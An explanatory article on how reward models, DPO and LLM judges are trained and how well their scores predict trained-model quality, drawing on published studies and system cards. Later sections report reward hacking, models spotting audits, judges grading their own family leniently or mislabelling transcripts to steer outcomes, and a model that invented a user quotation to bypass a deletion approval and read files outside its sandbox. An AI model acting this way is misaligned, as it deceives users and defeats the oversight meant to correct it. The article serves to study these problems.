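# Reward models, automated judges and real alignment outcomes: how well the scores used in training predict what the trained model is like

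## What are reward models, direct preference optimisation and automated judges, and why does training rely on them?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word from a large body of text. This makes it fluent and well informed, but text on the internet includes errors, insults and bad advice, and a good predictor reproduces those too. Developers therefore follow this pre-training with post-training, in which they adjust the model to behave as an assistant should. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) adopted the goal, from earlier work, of making a model helpful, honest and harmless.

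An optimisation algorithm needs a number to raise, and nobody knows how to write helpfulness or honesty as a formula. People can often recognise a good answer, but they cannot judge responses as fast as training produces them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on two models, describes a training run with 8,192 responses in each update. The developers took the resulting model forward after 120 updates, or nearly a million responses, each subject to a length limit that started at 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). One person spending a minute on each response would need about 16,000 hours, or eight working years.

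Developers train models using substitutes for human judgement. A reward model learns from records of which responses people preferred, then gives any new response a numerical score. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare responses. Both are automated assessors, meaning they score responses in place of a person. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the same kind of preference records, without a separate scorer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it amounts to a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

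### Preference data and the Bradley–Terry model

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is also no single correct response to imitate. A developer therefore takes a prompt, samples two or more responses, and asks a person or another model which is better. The prompts, responses and verdicts make up preference data.

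One example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, who had succeeded Zuma, and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer. The record doesn't show whether the rater cared about the correct name, the full sentence or the polite caveat, and a reward model trained on many such records could learn to favour any of the three.

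To turn choices into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring response a to response b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs in the data, with a as the response that the rater preferred:

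loss = −log σ(r(a) − r(b))

A reward model's loss on a pair of responses is 0.31 if it scores the preferred response 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, so training changes the model most on the pairs it gets wrong. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu and colleagues show that, in the simplest version, training the reward model is a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

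The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt would not change its predictions. A score of 7 therefore has meaning only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

The model also treats disagreement between people as noise around one shared score, and the data can rarely be used to check this assumption. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observed that the vast majority of datasets at the time either relied on a single rater or released only the aggregated verdict. In such data, a response that 51% of people prefer can look the same as one that everybody prefers.

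### Training against a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and simulated robots to move, without giving them access to the true reward function. Instead, people compared short clips of behaviour, giving feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environment. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

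Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the idea to language models. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on written demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts. They then fitted a reward model to the contractors' rankings of responses to 33,000 prompts. Finally they ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, on 31,000 prompts for which they had no human labels at all. In that last step the reward model supplied the verdicts, and the policy π changed to maximise

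E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy generates, E is the average over both, and π₀ is the policy before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures how far the new distribution over responses has moved from the old one, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. For a single response, the penalty is β times the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as probable, its reward is reduced by 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23.

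The penalty is needed because the reward model learned from responses like the starting policy's, and its scores are most reliable for similar responses. The penalty also preserves some variety in the policy's responses, which could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Many later pipelines replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO changes how the policy learns from the scores, but they still come from the same sort of assessor.

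RLHF became popular because it worked. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The preference figures came from people, so the improvement was not just in the reward model's score.

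Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without any further training. The developer samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. When N is 1, the reward model has no influence. As N grows, the chosen response depends more on the reward model's scores, so researchers can easily adjust the strength of optimisation by changing N.

### How DPO does without the reward model

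RLHF is a cumbersome procedure, with several models in memory at once and constant sampling from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to reach the same mathematical objective with an ordinary classification loss. Their derivation starts from a known result: for any reward r, the policy that exactly maximises the RLHF objective is

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

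In words, take each response's starting probability, multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is far too expensive to compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward of a response is now a statement about how much more probable the best policy makes it, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome term cancels. What remains is a loss in which the policy's own probabilities stand where the reward model's scores used to be:

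DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] − β log [π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)] )

Minimising this loss makes the preferred response, a, more probable relative to the rejected response, b, and gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. If β is 0.1, the ratio of the two probabilities must change by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000, for a predicted preference of 73%. Small changes in the probabilities of a few hundred tokens are enough to produce this shift, because the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities.

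Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality, because every reward function that the Bradley–Terry model can distinguish corresponds to some policy in this form. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. The equivalence applies to the ideal solution, but Chen and colleagues found that in practice DPO training rarely corrects a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly. DPO also learns from a fixed set of responses (off-policy data), whereas PPO learns from responses that the policy has just generated (on-policy data).

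### Judges, rubrics and reward models that reason

Human judgements are slow to collect and often inconsistent on difficult material. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes a shift from human raters to LLM judges for these reasons. In the simplest setup, a developer asks an off-the-shelf model which of two responses is better and trains on its answers. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model critiques and revises responses according to written principles and also produces preference labels. Other developers have the model being trained grade its own responses. LLM judges are also used to evaluate finished models by estimating a win rate, the share of prompts on which a model's response beats a baseline's. These judges have known biases, including a tendency to favour long answers.

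Many developers now give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for the prompt at hand. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. For a request to summarise a tenancy agreement, the rubric might give 3 points for stating the rent, 2 for stating the notice period and 1 for staying under 200 words. A summary under 200 words that states the rent but omits the notice period earns 4 out of 6. The developer can see which criterion it failed, whereas an ordinary reward model gives only a single score. However, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, the reward then depends strongly on the quality of the model that checks the criteria.

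A third kind of assessor, the generative reward model, writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reads a conversation and two candidate responses, analyses the strengths and weaknesses of each, scores both for helpfulness and then ranks them. It began as a general reasoning model. NVIDIA's earlier report, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), describes how such a model is trained to assess responses through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good judgements on human preference data and some synthetic safety data. The report favours generative reward models over Bradley–Terry ones, arguing that they generalise better and so reduce the risk of reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

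The published recipes of 2026 mix these tools, and generative assessors have taken over much of the work that single-number reward models used to do:

- *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops the single-number reward model altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify it relies on rubrics and a generative reward model, and the policy itself plays that part, so that one network learns to answer and to judge at the same time.
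- *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) has a generative reward model compare each response with a fixed reference, with a penalty to restrain length. For research reports, an LLM judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied.
- The alignment stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* also compares responses with a fixed one, written by an openly available Google model, and averages the scores on separate rubric items.
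- *GLM-5* (2026) keeps all three types of signal. Its developers found single-number reward models efficient and steady but easier to exploit, and generative ones harder to exploit but noisier, and they added fixed rules for whatever rules can express.

DPO is still used between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as in the openly documented Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI (*Olmo 3*, 2025). According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the data for that stage included 125,000 pairs of responses judged by a GPT model. For another 125,000 pairs, the developers used no judge and treated a large model's response as better than a much smaller model's.

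### Evaluating with a score and training on it

Developers usually check an assessor by how well it agrees with known answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts with responses from 20 models and some written by people. For most prompts, the assessor has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best reward model in the comparison averaged 84.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the LLM judges tested on the same material, reached 79.5%.

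Accuracy in such a test is an average over a fixed set of responses, which the assessor's scores cannot change. During training, the policy generates responses, the assessor scores them, and the policy changes to produce more of whatever scored well. The RLHF objective is therefore an average over a set of responses that shifts towards those the assessor scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

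Suppose a reward model ranks responses perfectly, except that one response in a thousand contains a quirk that gets it a far higher score than anything else. Only about one random pair in 500 would contain the quirk, so the reward model would still be at least 99.8% accurate on random pairs. But best-of-16 sampling would select a quirky response on 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 would select one on 63%. Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update makes the quirk more common in the next batch, until the policy produces it by default. The KL penalty slows this, but it applies equally to good and bad changes.

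Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it tends to stop being a good measure. In reward-model training, overoptimisation is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls.

One defence, which Ouyang and colleagues noted, is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses, refit the reward model and repeat. In practice, most of their comparisons still came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so much of the time their reward model was scoring responses from a different source than the ones it had learned from. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that training against an unchanging written rubric also leads to reward hacking, and its remedy is to add a new criterion whenever the policy starts to overfit the old ones.

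### Why developers accept the risk

The most obvious reason to use reward models and automated judges in training is cost. Chen and colleagues call human win rate the gold standard for judging a model, but it is expensive, and its results can depend on the size and make-up of the group of raters. A reward model or automated judge can use a limited number of human judgements to score any number of responses. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 say that they needed only a minimal set of human annotations once the model being trained could act as its own judge.

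Human rating can also slow on-policy training, because each batch of responses must be scored before the next update can begin. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes human annotation during training as especially expensive. Song reports that raters often disagree on complex reasoning and coding tasks, which limits what any reward model could learn from their ratings.

Developers can avoid much of this when a program can check the answer, as with a maths problem that has a known solution or code that has tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses such checks in place of a learned score, and most of the pipelines above run it alongside RLHF or after DPO. But most of what people ask for has no reference answer. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted the requests that OpenAI's customers had sent to early InstructGPT models, open-ended text generation made up 45.6%, brainstorming 11.2% and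 chat 8.4%. Classification, extraction and questions about a supplied text, where a program could plausibly compare the output with a reference answer, together made up 8%.

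## What counts as a real alignment outcome, and how do studies measure it?

An alignment outcome is how helpful, honest and safe a trained model actually is, regardless of the score used to train it. Nobody can observe this directly, so to learn whether a higher score brought a better model, researchers have to choose a second measure and treat it as the truth. They will find only the errors that the two measures don't share. If the reward model and the people who check the trained model both overrate long answers, longer answers will look like an improvement.

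These second measures vary widely in how closely they resemble the training signal. Much of the numerical evidence about overoptimisation comes from the ones that resemble it closely, because they require fewer resources.

### A larger reward model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set out to measure how true quality changes as a policy moves further towards what a reward model favours. They needed judgements of the policy's responses at many stages, and a large number at each stage because the differences were often small. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model take the place of people:

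1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which had learned from contractors' rankings, and defined its scores as the truth. This was the gold reward model.
2. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one.
3. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They held back 10% of the pairs to measure each proxy's loss on unseen data.
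4. They optimised a policy against one proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO. The gold model played no part in this step.
5. They scored the policy's responses with both reward models at many stages and plotted the two scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

A gold score costs almost nothing, so the researchers could run best-of-N up to N = 60,000 and repeat the experiment for many sizes of reward model and dataset. In a typical run, the gold score rose at first and later fell. Because the gold model both labels the data and scores the results, any gap between the proxy and gold scores must come from what the proxy failed to learn about the gold model.

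However, the gold model only estimates what some contractors preferred, and it shares its architecture with the proxies and the policy. Suppose the contractors rarely looked up references, so the gold model scores impressive citations highly whether or not the cited work exists. A proxy trained on its labels will learn to do the same, and a policy trained against that proxy may invent more citations. Both scores would then rise, and the result would look like an improvement. The design therefore can't measure anything that people fail to notice, and it will understate the gap for such qualities.

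The gold score can also overstate how much the responses get worse. Like any reward model, the gold model is less reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on, so part of the fall in the gold score may be the gold model's own error.

### Public votes and checkable answers

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained language models against different reward models and had people compare the results on Chatbot Arena, a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. As a cheaper test, they also assembled 16,038 votes that 6,120 people had cast on 20 well-known models, in more than 100 languages, and checked how well reward models' scores matched them.

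Votes like these reflect what people want when they use models for their own purposes. Each person cast fewer than three votes on average, so one rater's taste has little effect. Training is the main expense, since each reward model under test needs its own full RLHF run.

But visitors often have no reason to check a date or run the code, so a confident wrong answer can win. Frick and colleagues also removed conversations that an automated filter flagged as potentially harmful. This was sensible for a public dataset, but it leaves little evidence about how a model handles dangerous requests.

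To measure correctness, they used five benchmarks whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following precise instructions. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt from the same model, marked every response right or wrong, and tested whether reward models scored the right ones higher. Length was little help in identifying correct responses, since a baseline that judged by verbosity picked the correct one in 46% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

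Automatic marking takes little effort, but it generally checks only the final result. A model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question after nonsensical reasoning. Partly for this reason, Frick and colleagues discarded most prompts on which fewer than 10% of the responses were correct. They also assumed that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, which is reasonable for maths problems. But maths problems can't be used to test whether a model flatters its users or helps somebody write a threatening letter.

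### Expert checking, and how often raters disagree

An expert with enough time can look up an answer's references, run its code and follow its argument to the end. Time matters because RLHF can teach a model to persuade hurried raters that wrong answers are right. Expert time is expensive, so studies usually check only small samples this way.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tests whether instructions to pursue profit lead models to behave badly. A panel of LLM judges scored all 3,600 trials in the main experiment, and two people, one with expertise in safety and compliance, coded a sample of 100 observations. The two people gave the same code in 76 cases. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.81 in a version that gives partial credit for near misses, so most of their disagreements were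 probably between neighbouring categories.

Raters disagree about preferences to a similar extent. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At that rate, even a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match an individual rater's label on at most 84% of pairs, so a reward model with 80% accuracy on such labels might be close to the maximum. Gao and colleagues' gold model always gives the same pair the same label, so this limit doesn't apply to its proxies.

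Liu and colleagues describe two ways of modelling disagreement. Researchers can multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number for each rater's reliability. For a gap of 1, a rater with a reliability of 2 would choose the higher-scoring response 88% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0.5 would choose it 62% of the time. This method still assumes one shared score for each response and treats disagreement as noise. Researchers can instead fit different scores for different people or groups, which allows for differences in values.

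Liu and colleagues argue that researchers must first decide whose preference they want to estimate: the average person's, a group's, an individual's, or a compromise that holds up when people disagree. This decision affects how a trained model is judged. If 60% of users want blunt medical answers and 40% want gentle ones, a model that is blunt with everyone would score well on average preference even though it fails 40% of users.

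### Is preference the right target?

All these ways of counting votes assume that a model should satisfy preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a record of choices leaves out. A single score also requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable. Someone choosing between a job abroad and one near their ageing parents may have no settled ranking, but a reward model will assign one anyway.

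Preferences also change, sometimes because of the system meant to serve them. A user whom a chatbot constantly praises may come to want praise, and a developer who measured only current preferences would count this as success. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually answer a narrow question. A contractor who judges how well a response follows the instructions hasn't considered whether it is good for the user overall. They think reward models trained on such judgements are unlikely to generalise beyond the context in which the judgements were made, and that DPO has the same limits. They propose that developers align a system with the standards of its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards.

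A defender of preferences can reply that the target should be informed preferences, meaning what the user would want with more knowledge or after reflection. That would rule out the persuasive wrong answer, since a user who knew it was wrong wouldn't choose it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but say it gives no guidance when a person's new values are no better informed than the old ones. They also grant that a learned reward can be adequate for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another.

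The practical difficulty with their own proposal is that somebody still has to decide whether a response meets the standard for the role. They acknowledge that even formal theories of reasoning would ultimately need testing against human judgements. For measurement, their critique changes the question raters answer more than it reduces the need for raters. A rater who asks whether a response was accurate, or whether it served the user's interests, may reach a different verdict from one who asks which response was more pleasant to read. The first two questions are more likely to expose a model that has learned to please.

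### Automated audits of finished models

Developers now use LLM judges to answer such questions on a large scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, describes an audit in which an investigator model works from about 2,100 scenario descriptions and runs about 4,100 sessions with each model under study. The investigator can play the user, write the system prompt, supply tools and rewind the conversation. A separate judge model then scores each session on several dozen qualities, including breaches of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, false claims to have finished a task, sycophancy, and whether the model's actions support its users' flourishing.

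An audit can therefore cover welfare and role standards, over many steps of a task, without data on what people prefer. It takes a great deal of computing and many days of expert time. The average scores depend on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave, so they are mainly useful for comparing models.

Anthropic released an open-source auditing tool called Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a first trial on 14 models, Anthropic had LLM judges score the conversations and flag the most concerning ones for people to read. This saves labour, but people who read only the flagged conversations will not find problems the judges missed in the others.

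A better check is to compare a judge's scores with the scores people give the same transcripts. Anthropic did this for Bloom, a companion tool that generates many scenarios for a single behaviour. Its researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and scored them with 11 judge models. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 0.47 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.23 for its open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, so an audit's results could depend heavily on which model is the judge. Because there were so few transcripts, even the 0.86 is uncertain, with a 95% range of roughly 0.74 to 0.92. Claude models may also have done well partly because they share Anthropic's idea of what each behaviour looks like with the researchers who labelled the transcripts.

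Bloom's developers also ran a test that didn't depend on human opinions of transcripts. They instructed models to show ten specific quirks, such as flattery, and checked whether Bloom could tell these models from the ordinary versions. It could for nine of the ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself at a similar rate. Planted quirks are a fairly easy test, however, because a model instructed to flatter does so openly.

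In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, the panel of LLM judges agreed with one human coder in 76% of cases and with the other in 90%. The panel agreed with each coder at least as often as the two coders agreed with each other. Human validation can't establish much more than this when the coders themselves disagree, and it doesn't reveal mistakes that people and judges share.

Some researchers validate a judge against another LLM. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) scores models with Claude Haiku 4.5 and tests those scores by having GPT-4.1-mini rate 100 of the same completions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Both approaches can reveal the peculiarities of one judge, but not errors that all the judges learned from similar data.

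Judges may also favour models from their own family. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them, although the judge in the September audit was an earlier model, Mythos 5. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models acting as agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened afterwards.

Even a perfect judge could assess only how the model behaves during the audit, and many models can detect that they are being tested. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible moves by the auditor back for revision. Together, the two changes reduced signs that Claude models had detected the test by a median of 47%. They also led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but these lower scores didn't mean the models were better. The models had apparently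 overlooked the temptations, which were now less conspicuous.

Anthropic lists further blind spots in its September audit, including very long tasks, groups of models working together, non-English conversations, and tasks that cannot be completed without breaking the rules.

As audits succeed, they also risk becoming training targets. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on the automated audit, and in a separate experiment it had Claude train other models to do better on public alignment benchmarks. To limit overlap between training and evaluation, Anthropic says it didn't reuse the tools, prompts or detailed scenarios from training in the evaluations for its September assessment, except where noted.

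### Conduct in deployment

A model's behavior in real use is the measure furthest from the training signal and closest to what developers care about. Anthropic monitors how its models behave inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, Claude Fable 5.1, which is Mythos 5.1 with additional safeguards, got around a restriction to finish a task. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model made up a quotation from the user.

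Audits are poorly suited to finding behaviour this rare. If something happens in one session in 10,000, an audit of 4,100 sessions has only about a one-in-three chance of including it. Deployment provides far more sessions, but the behaviour may do harm before anyone notices it. People can't read all the records, so Anthropic again uses an automated system to search them, and it can miss problems that its designers didn't anticipate. Researchers also can't replay the same week with a model trained on a different reward, which makes it hard to trace bad behaviour to the training signal.

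Outsiders sometimes notice problems that the developer's own measures miss. In one of thousands of trials, an external partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, the closed environment set up for the test. The partner searched its older records and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. But outside evaluators also caught more serious incidents during cybersecurity tests. After those, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", even though its audit had rated Mythos 5.1 as better behaved than Mythos 5.

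## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better model?

A more accurate reward model usually produces a better policy, but mainly because very bad reward models produce bad policies. Among reward models a developer might seriously consider, accuracy on standard tests has only weakly predicted which will train the best policy. Accuracy is a better predictor when the reward model is only used to pick the best of several responses.

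Researchers test this by training copies of one policy with different reward models, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the results. Most of these experiments are small because of the cost. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of the reward model, because each version also differs from the last in many other ways.

Most of these studies report a correlation between some measure of the trained policy and reward-model accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model ranks in the same order as the reference labels. A Pearson correlation of 1 means policy quality rises in a straight line with accuracy. A correlation of 0 means there is no such trend, and a negative correlation means more accurate reward models tend to produce worse policies. Spearman correlation is the same calculation applied to rankings.

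### Ten reward models with different amounts of noise

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, built ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 105,000 preference pairs. For each one, they swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a different share of the pairs. They treated each reward model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. They also optimised a policy against each of the ten, once with best-of-N at N = 1,280 and once with PPO and no KL penalty.

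The researchers wanted to know the policy regret, meaning how much gold reward is lost by optimising the proxy instead of the gold reward. An exact figure would require the best policy that exists within a given KL divergence, and nobody can compute that. They used a substitute called the normalised drop ratio:

NDR = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π\*) − J(π₀)]

J is a policy's average gold reward, and π₀ is the starting policy. The policy π comes from optimising the proxy, and π\* comes from optimising the gold reward with identical settings. Suppose the starting policy averages 2 points, training on the gold reward raises this to 5, and training on the proxy raises it to 4.1. The ratio is 2.1 / 3, or 0.7, so training on the proxy achieved 70% of the improvement that training on the gold reward did. Despite the name, a higher ratio is better. A ratio of 0 means no improvement, and a negative ratio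 means that training on the proxy lowered the average gold reward.

The Pearson correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in the ratio for best-of-N and 41% for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy could produce policies with quite different ratios.

A reward model's accuracy on one type of prompt also poorly predicted PPO's results on that type. For maths prompts, accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results but only 0.15 with PPO results. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO training on one type of prompt affects results on others, since all of them change the same policy.

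The researchers tried to build a more predictive test. Scoring five responses to each prompt instead of two helped slightly, raising the Spearman correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. Taking the test responses from the model they were going to train did not consistently help. The quality of the responses mattered more. The most informative test pairs for best-of-N paired a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO paired an excellent response with a middling one. This is probably because PPO pushes the policy further, so the reward model mostly compares good responses.

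Randomly flipped labels are a simpler kind of error than those of real reward models, which tend to share systematic mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, that a policy can learn to exploit. In a follow-up with best-of-N, Wen and colleagues varied the reward models in more realistic ways. Accuracy predicted the outcome much less well when the reward models were trained on different amounts of data than when they were trained on the same data but had different underlying models. Reward models from different developers usually differ in both.

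### Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than best-of-N

Malik and colleagues tested whether scores on RewardBench 2 predict results with both methods. For best-of-N, they generated 16 responses to each prompt with an early version of Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For each of 113 reward models, they selected the response it scored highest, then graded the selected responses on seven benchmarks covering maths, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. The Pearson correlation between these benchmark results and the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores was 0.87.

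That figure depends partly on using a fairly weak model to write the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but too many of the 16 responses were already correct, so the choice of reward model made less difference.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before training, it averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The results fall into four groups:

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
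|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with training data that included Tulu's | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, with deliberately flipped labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, with only another developer's preference data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

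In the first group, a gap of almost 19 points on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only about 56. Very low scores were still a useful warning. The reward model that scored 6.1, far below the 25 expected from random guessing, made the policy much worse than it was before training.

The plateau may look flatter than it would in practice because Malik and colleagues tried a variety of settings and report the best checkpoint from each run. If a policy improved and then deteriorated, these figures wouldn't show the deterioration.

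### The lineage effect

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and were the best at choosing among the Tulu model's responses. But PPO with these reward models improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, compared with 5.4 to 6.6 points for the first group in the table.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning the chain of models from which a model descends. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both began as the same pre-trained Llama model, but their developers post-trained them separately, and sharing a pre-trained model was apparently not enough. The two Tulu-based reward models trained on another developer's data also did worse than the first group, which suggests that the reward model should also have learned from prompts like those used in PPO.

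The Llama-based reward models chose well among 16 of Tulu's responses, so the problem can't simply be that they misjudged those responses. The problem appeared only once training began to change the policy. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

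This advice is useful, but it is based on three reward models with one alternative starting point. The researchers also used only reward models that split text into tokens the same way as the policy, so they didn't test less closely related models. Lineage isn't decisive for every training method, either. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve a policy from the same family, while one from InternLM2, an unrelated family, clearly improved it.

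### What happened when people judged the trained models

Frick and colleagues compared nine popular reward models that had all done well on the original RewardBench, a 2024 test with one preferred and one rejected response for each prompt. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring response to each prompt with another chosen at random. They then used DPO to train nine copies of the Llama model, one on each reward model's pairs.

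Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the models, or about 190 for each pair. The starting Llama model was rated 1178. Five of the trained models rated higher, at 1189 to 1216, and the other four rated 1172 to 1176. The margin of error was about 10 points, so those four were no better than the starting model and may have been slightly worse.

Even the best result was a modest lead of 38 points, which on Chatbot Arena's Elo scale means winning about 55% of the time. Using a larger reward model didn't help much either. The policy trained with the largest one, Nemotron-4 340B, got the lowest rating, and InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter reward model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter one.

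Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with these ratings. This doesn't mean that a lower score is better in general, because all nine reward models came from the top of the leaderboard, where differences are small and may partly reflect how closely each developer had tuned its model to the test. Malik and colleagues found some sign of such tuning. Scores on the old and new versions of RewardBench agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for those the team had trained itself.

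Accuracy on real users' votes was a much better predictor. Frick and colleagues measured it across categories such as coding, maths, and easy and hard prompts. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the ratings better than its average or best accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest this is because a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area during training, even if the reward model is strong elsewhere.

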